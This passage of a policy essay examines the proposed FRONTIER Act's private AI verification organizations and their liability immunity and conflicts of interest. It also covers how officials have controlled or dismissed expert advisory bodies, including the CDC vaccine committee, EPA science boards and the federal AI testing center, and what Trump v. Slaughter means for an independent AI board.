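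IVOs would have far more protection from lawsuits than rating agencies. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove that by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO deliberately approved a dangerous model that then did $10 billion in property damage, the property's owners couldn't sue it. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but the civil penalties in that section apply only to developers. The IVO could lose its licence, and its staff could still be prosecuted under general laws against lying to the government.

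Some immunity is sensible. No small organization could insure itself against a catastrophe, and experience with credit ratings suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. But Congress could keep the immunity for honest mistakes and still fine an IVO for deliberate misconduct.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted the IVO model, argued that licensed organizations would compete, improve their methods and answer for "real-world outcomes", whereas a test written into law would soon be obsolete. The argument about obsolete tests is good, but research on ratings suggests that assessors may compete for clients by being lenient, and the bill's main penalty, revoking a license, might come only after a disaster. Fathom itself wanted the government to have more ways to make developers fix problems before a catastrophe becomes imminent.

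The market would also be tiny. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). International ethics rules for accountants treat an audit firm's independence as at risk if one publicly listed client provides more than 15% of its fees for two years running. An IVO with no other work would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven very large developers in the country. An IVO with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left. Under the bill, however, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the IVO market and its independence.

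A central pool would remove most of this pressure. The Under Secretary could charge very large developers a fee, assign each developer an IVO for a fixed period and pay the IVO from the pool. The bill already has the Under Secretary charge large developers for the cost of registering them. Anthropic's draft bill, which also relies on private evaluators, could use the same system. But the evaluators would then depend on the government official who assigned their work.

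The system might also never start. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence, so an Under Secretary who found every applicant inadequate could postpone the duty indefinitely. A fallback date, after which government staff would do the assessments, would ensure that they took place even if no IVO were licensed.

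### Expert panels on licences

The expert panels that would advise on IVO licences could be valuable to the Under Secretary, who has to approve every applicant's methods and is unlikely to know virology, computer security and model training equally well. A panel of virologists, for example, could warn that an applicant's test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would miss the steps where beginners usually fail.

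The bill includes almost no detail on how the panels would work. It doesn't specify who chooses the experts, how many there should be, or whether they may work for developers or for rival IVOs. It also doesn't require the Under Secretary to consult a panel before deciding. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would probably require balanced membership and open meetings, but no law would require the Under Secretary to respond to a panel's advice. Congress could give the panels the same right to a response that the SEC committee has, and require the Under Secretary to explain any decision that goes against a panel within 30 days.

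### State audit laws

California has considered stronger outside checks than it has adopted. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required an independent audit every year. SB 53, which he signed, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. These disclosures can show that a company relied mostly on its own staff, but the law doesn't require the company to hire outside auditors or evaluators.

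Another California bill, SB 813, proposed something closer to IVOs in 2025. As introduced, it would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. The FRONTIER Act protects the assessor instead. Under SB 813, developers would have had more to gain from finding a lenient certifier, because a certificate could have saved them a lot of money in court.

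The House bill's ban on "new substantive obligations" under state law would apply to outside audits. "New" could mean either passed after the federal law or additional to its requirements. Illinois, which already has a law on frontier models, could argue that Congress meant to leave existing duties alone, while a developer could argue that any duty beyond the federal ones is new.

### Safeguards from finance that the bill leaves out

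| Safeguard | Experience in finance | FRONTIER Act's rule for IVOs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee doesn't depend on the result | Rating agencies agreed to this for mortgage securities in 2008 | Left to regulations |
| Limits on selling advice to a client | Congress imposed them on accountants in 2002 | Left to regulations |
| Wait before an assessor's staff take senior jobs with a client | One year for senior finance jobs at audit clients | Left to regulations |
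| Disclosure when a client changes assessor | Listed companies must report a change of auditor within four business days | None |
| Someone other than the client chooses the assessor | The Senate voted for it in 2010, but the SEC never adopted it | None |
| Government checks on the assessor | The SEC examines rating agencies every year | Licensing, and extra assessments when the Under Secretary orders them |
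| Liability for bad assessments | S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 over its ratings before the crisis | Immunity with one narrow exception |

Several of the accounting rules date from the collapse of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. A critical audit would have put both fees at risk. An IVO that also sold a developer safety training or test software would have the same conflict of interest. The lack of a rule on dismissals may matter just as much, since a developer could replace an IVO it found troublesome after six months without telling the public why.

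Financial regulators can judge these safeguards much more easily because borrowers default often. Researchers can collect thousands of AAA ratings, count the defaults and see which agency was too generous. An IVO might approve every frontier model for ten years without a catastrophe, and nobody would know whether its methods were good or it had been lucky. Even if each year's approved models carried a 2% chance of disaster, a lenient IVO would have about an 82% chance of getting through the decade without one. The Under Secretary would have to judge IVOs on more limited evidence, such as whether another team finds the same flaws as the IVO and whether the IVO notices problems that the government has planted in a test model.

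## Protecting experts from the government that appoints them

Many safeguards against AI companies' influence give officials more power over the experts. Assessors paid from a central pool, for example, would have less reason to please developers and more reason to please the Under Secretary of Commerce. An advisory board has the same problem, because the officials who choose its members can usually dismiss them too.

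Officials can also leave seats empty until a board has no quorum. They can choose a question with a convenient answer, as the FDA did when it asked its advisers about one trial of an Alzheimer's drug and then approved the drug on different grounds. If no statute protects a body, officials can give it a new boss or close it, as they did with the Homeland Security AI board. They can keep meetings private by giving the work to a group whose only formal members are officials. Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force consulted energy companies privately in 2001. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) didn't apply to the task force because no outsider had a vote.

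Officials can do all of this without any help from industry, and a member's financial disclosure form won't reveal it.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to the patient. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members on 9 June 2025 and began appointing new ones two days later.

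Kennedy wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that "persistent conflicts of interest" had plagued the committee. He cited a congressional investigation from 2000, which found that four of the eight members who voted on a rotavirus vaccine in 1998 had ties to companies developing competing vaccines. He also cited a 2009 report by his department's inspector general, which found omissions on 97% of the disclosure forms that CDC advisers filed in 2007. An omission is not itself a conflict, and the report covered all of the CDC's committees, not just this one. But it also found that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64% of the advisers, so its screening was poor at the time.

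The evidence of conflicts among the members Kennedy dismissed is much weaker. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17. Members declare their own conflicts, so the true figure could be higher, but Kennedy didn't publish evidence of hidden ties.

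Kennedy also wrote that most members probably meant well but worked in a system whose incentives enforced a pro-industry orthodoxy. This claim is close to James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, and is one that disclosure forms can't settle. If it were right, appointing some skeptics as terms ended would have addressed the problem. But the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of whom took their seats in 2024, and the health department complained that waiting for terms to end would have denied Trump's appointees a majority until 2028.

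The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued over changes to COVID vaccine recommendations, and they later challenged the new committee. The government replied that the committee's members all had advanced degrees and wide clinical and research experience. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Murphy (2026) concluded that the groups would probably win. The judge reviewed each member and found that at most six of the 15 had any meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist and an emergency doctor.

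ACIP's charter lists the expertise its members need, such as vaccine research or the use of vaccines in medical practice. Judge Murphy used that list to assess whether the committee had the fair balance that FACA requires, so he could find it unsuitable without deciding which views on vaccines were correct. Retsef Levi, one of the new members, said he didn't understand how a judge could think himself qualified to assess the members, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in tdefender, a newsletter sympathetic to the new panel.

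The federal court's order suspended 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken, as AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026) reported. The 17 dismissed members didn't get their seats back.

It also suspended a new childhood vaccination schedule. In January 2026 the CDC had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 on the advice of three other health officials, without asking ACIP. The only explanation in the record was that the president had ordered a review. Murphy held that the CDC couldn't bypass the committee, and that a presidential order didn't excuse the agency from giving reasons.

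### What happened after the ruling

The government filed its *Defendants Notice of Appeal* (2026) on 29 April, six weeks after the ruling. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who supports the dismissals, complained that the government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, he also says that government lawyers never submitted the members' CVs or other evidence of their experience. If so, the judge had to rely largely on short public biographies, so the ruling shows less about the members than it seems to.

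At the October hearing, one appeals judge said he couldn't tell what authority the suspension rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The court had not ruled by the end of the month. The part of the case about who sat on the committee was therefore at some risk on appeal, but the finding that the CDC couldn't bypass the committee was not being appealed.

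The committee has not met since December 2025. Kennedy could have appointed new members at any time, but a government lawyer told the appeals court that the department expected another lawsuit if he did. Demasi (2026) reported in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* that the department finally invited nominations on 30 October, with a deadline of 31 December.

The delay has affected patients. In August the FDA approved a new Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. If the committee doesn't recommend it by the end of 2026, insurers won't have to cover it until at least January 2029, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarizes a *Guardian* report. Suspending every vote also put on hold a September 2025 recommendation on preventing a respiratory virus, though the plaintiffs hadn't challenged it.

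An AI board could get stuck the same way. If the legal test couldn't change without the board's approval, an official who liked the old test could make unsuitable appointments, lose in court and then leave the seats empty. Congress could prevent this by letting earlier members serve until qualified successors are appointed, and by having the National Academies advise in the board's place if too few members remain.

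### The Environmental Protection Agency's ban on grant recipients

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred people who held EPA research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years and that this threatened their independence. The directive exempted state, local and tribal grant recipients, and put no similar limit on scientists who worked for the companies the agency regulated.

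Pruitt had a point, since a scientist who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to criticize it. But the rule mainly excluded university researchers, often because the agency had judged their work good enough to fund. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that academics' share of the EPA's main science board had fallen by about 27 percentage points.

Several groups sued, and in early 2020 the courts turned against the EPA:

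- In February a federal judge in New York ruled for the Natural Resources Defense Council because the agency hadn't given an adequate reason for changing its practice. In April she canceled the ban.
- In March the federal appeals court in Boston revived a suit by the Union of Concerned Scientists. It held that judges could review whether a committee was fairly balanced and free of inappropriate influence, but it didn't decide whether the EPA had broken those rules.
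- In April the federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA had failed to explain why it was departing from the government's ethics rules, under which a grant didn't automatically disqualify an adviser.

The EPA said in June 2020 that it wouldn't appeal the New York ruling. By then the ban had lasted about two and a half years, and the agency had filled many of the seats with other people.

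In 2018 the EPA also disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists on fine-particle air pollution. That left a committee of seven to review the evidence, and in 2019 the committee told the agency that the review needed more expertise. The former panelists met on their own and published advice to tighten the standard. The EPA kept the standard unchanged in 2020 and tightened it in 2024 under a different president.

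Administrations of both parties have dismissed advisers. In 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, removed every member of the agency's two most important science committees and invited them to reapply. He presented this as repairing the damage from Pruitt's policy, much as Kennedy later presented his own dismissals as repairing damage at the CDC.

A commerce secretary could use the same approach on an AI board. A rule against members with federal research grants would sound like an ethics reform, but it would remove many academic computer scientists and leave engineers from AI companies in place. A fair conflict-of-interest rule would list government and company money together and require the secretary to explain any difference in how it treats them.

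### What people win when they sue

FACA doesn't give anyone a right to sue, so plaintiffs usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. Groups directly affected by a committee's work can often bring a case about its balance. What they have won varies a great deal:

| Plaintiff | Complaint | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Anti-Hunger Coalition, 1983 | Business executives dominated a federal cost-cutting commission | The court accepted the membership because the commission's task was narrow |
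| Natural Resources Defense Council, 2020 | The EPA barred its grant recipients | The judge canceled the ban because the agency hadn't explained it |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2020 | The same ban made committees unbalanced and open to influence | The appeals court let the case continue |
| NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020 | A presidential commission on policing had only law-enforcement members | The judge let it publish its report only with a notice that it had violated FACA |
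| American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026 | The new vaccine committee lacked vaccine experts | The judge suspended 13 appointments and the committee's votes; appeal pending |

Plaintiffs have done better arguing that an agency gave no reason than asking a judge to decide which viewpoints a committee needs. The vaccine ruling is unusual because it stopped a committee from working. None of these plaintiffs has won a final ruling based solely on the rule against inappropriate influence. That rule is supposed to cover officials who pick members for their loyalty, but it is hard to prove why an official chose someone.

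The vaccine case suggests that Senator Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board needs membership requirements specific enough for a judge to check. Its last category of members is people with other knowledge that the commerce secretary thinks would help, which is almost impossible to review in court. A judge could verify compliance if the law required at least three members who had tested AI models for dangerous capabilities and two who had worked on biological weapons defense.

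Rules on balanced membership would be safest in the AI law itself, because a powerful board might fall outside FACA. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court remarked that the Preventive Services Task Force stopped being an advisory committee when Congress made its recommendations binding. In *Scheduling Order*, Murphy (2026) asked whether the same was true of the vaccine committee. *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) recounts the medical groups' reply that the committee still only advised, because its recommendations took effect when the CDC director adopted them. The judge then applied FACA. But if Congress made an AI board's criteria binding without writing its own rules on balance, the board could gain power without being required to have a fair membership.

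### The government's AI testing center

FACA doesn't protect CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, because its staff are federal employees. Congress also hasn't authorized the center, so officials can change its leaders, tasks and reporting line at any time. In 2026 they changed all three.

In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August members of Congress asked why.

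On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

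The Associated Press then reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Its statement mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, the risk report he had commissioned and "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology.

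Most of this comes from anonymous sources, but the two reports are consistent, and a White House official explained the move instead of denying it. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result for political reasons. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that someone could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. As long as the assessments are secret, outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.

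Some people think the move could help CAISSI by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. It had little influence as part of the Commerce Department. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government restricted access in June, but Transformer found that its evaluation had little effect on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders competed for the president's attention instead. A technical team that reports to the White House might at least be heard.

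Congress could let CAISSI brief the president in secret and still require it to publish its methods and main findings, with classified details removed. The White House could disagree with the findings, but the public would already have read them.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

For decades, Congress protected some regulators by placing them on independent commissions and allowing the president to dismiss them only for a stated cause. The Supreme Court ended that protection for agencies like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and didn't accuse them of misconduct.

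On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that those who exercise it for him must answer to him. The Court considered the FTC's powers plainly executive, since the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies, imposes orders and sues for penalties. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners.

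Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress may limit the reasons for dismissing such officials, citing the Constitution's text and history and long practice by Congress and presidents. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes her warning that the ruling gives the president a power "unknown even to the English Crown".

Suppose Congress created a five-member AI Safety Commission that could write the legal test, suspend models and fine developers. The president could now fire any member, even if the law set fixed terms. If the members voted three to two to suspend a favored company's model, the president could fire one of the three, and the next vote might be two to two. The president could also appoint a replacement, subject to Senate confirmation, before another vote.

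The ruling leaves room for exceptions, and the Court suggested that the Federal Reserve may be one because of its historical role in monetary policy. An AI agency has no comparable history to rely on. In a separate case the same day, the Court found that the administration had fired a Federal Reserve official for cause without first giving her a chance to argue her side (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

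The more useful exception is for bodies that exercise no executive power. The Supreme Court also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work. A board that investigates AI accidents and reports to Congress would therefore be easier to protect than one that can suspend a model. Congress might also be able to protect members of a purely advisory board inside the Commerce Department, but the Court didn't settle that.

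Congress has a reasonable argument for protecting AI experts' jobs if they only advise, but if their criteria bind companies, it probably has to let a politically appointed official dismiss them. In *Braidwood*, the health secretary's ability to dismiss the Task Force's members helped make their binding recommendations constitutional.

### The case for political control

The best argument against insulated experts is that voters can't remove them. The Supreme Court wrote that "the people know whom to thank" when officials use power well and whom to fire when they use it badly. A president who promises stricter AI rules and wins an election should be able to deliver them, even if the previous president's appointees prefer the old ones.

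Insulation can also protect a captured board. Suppose a president filled an AI board with former employees of the largest developers for seven-year terms, and the board set a threshold that none of those companies' models met. If the next president couldn't remove the members, a rule meant to protect experts from politics would protect the companies. Insulation from the president also doesn't free a board from politics. The Court quoted Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, who wrote as a professor in 2001 that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's control over it.

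Independent experts can also be wrong. In 1998 the vaccine committee recommended a rotavirus vaccine that turned out to cause a rare bowel obstruction. The committee withdrew its recommendation in 1999, after doctors reported cases. Experts judging AI may not get evidence of a mistake so quickly, so an elected official needs some way to overrule them.

Malone News' *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* makes a version of this argument about the vaccine ruling, which suspended the appointment of Robert Malone, the publisher of Malone News. The piece describes the case as a judge blocking reforms that Trump and Kennedy had a mandate to make. Murphy essentially answered that Congress had also been elected and had passed laws about how officials should make these changes.

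These arguments justify letting officials reject advice, which is different from letting them choose the advice they receive. An official who overrules a board takes responsibility for the decision, but one who replaces the board and follows the new members' advice can claim to be following the science.

The vaccine case shows why officials may still want to replace the members. Under Murphy's reading of the law, the CDC had to wait for a recommendation before changing the schedule, so a committee that declined to make one could hold up a policy the president wanted. For AI, Congress could give the board 60 days to advise and then let the commerce secretary decide either way, with published reasons. The secretary would have less to gain from replacing the members because the board couldn't block a change.

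### What an AI board could still rely on

Even if an official can dismiss experts, Congress can make it slower and more embarrassing to control them.

**Fixed, staggered terms** limit how many seats become vacant during one presidency. If a 12-member board had six-year terms and two ended each year, a president would fill eight seats in four years without dismissing anyone, but wouldn't have appointed a majority until the fourth year. Warner's bill doesn't require staggering. Staggered terms wouldn't stop dismissals unless the law also limited them, but to replace many members at once, a president would have to fire them openly instead of letting their terms expire together.

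**Outside nominations** do more to limit the official's choice of replacements. If the National Academies nominated three candidates for each seat, a secretary who dismissed the whole board would have to choose the new members from another Academies list. The list would need a deadline, and the law should say what happens if the secretary rejects everyone on it.

Publishing the board's advice is probably the simplest protection. If the board had to post its report when it sent it to the secretary, officials couldn't hold back an unwelcome draft. The former air-pollution panelists could publish without the EPA's help because most of the relevant studies were public. AI experts would have a harder time, since their evidence might include classified tests or a developer's trade secrets. The law should therefore let them publish a summary even if they lose access to that evidence.

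**Dedicated funding** is harder to guarantee. H.R. 9363, a House bill to write the testing center into law, would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's present budget. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need about $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An authorization only permits Congress to provide the money, and a later spending bill can provide less. Fees from large developers could be steadier, but only if the law let the center spend them without a new vote each year. Congress would also need to set the fees by formula so that the center didn't have to negotiate with the companies it tests.

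Reporting directly to Congress would help if the White House couldn't edit the reports first. A banking law already lets agencies including the Securities and Exchange Commission send Congress testimony and legislative recommendations without prior approval from other officials, as long as they state that the views are their own. A similar clause would help CAISSI, though the president could still fire its director for unwelcome testimony.

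Congress could go further and put an expert board in the legislative branch. The head of the GAO, for example, appoints the 17 members of the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress on health spending. The president can't dismiss them. A similar AI commission could recommend changes to the legal test every year and comment on the commerce secretary's decisions, but it couldn't adopt binding criteria or suspend a model.

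An expert body under the legislature instead of the executive would still depend on politicians. Congress had its own expert body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority stopped funding it.
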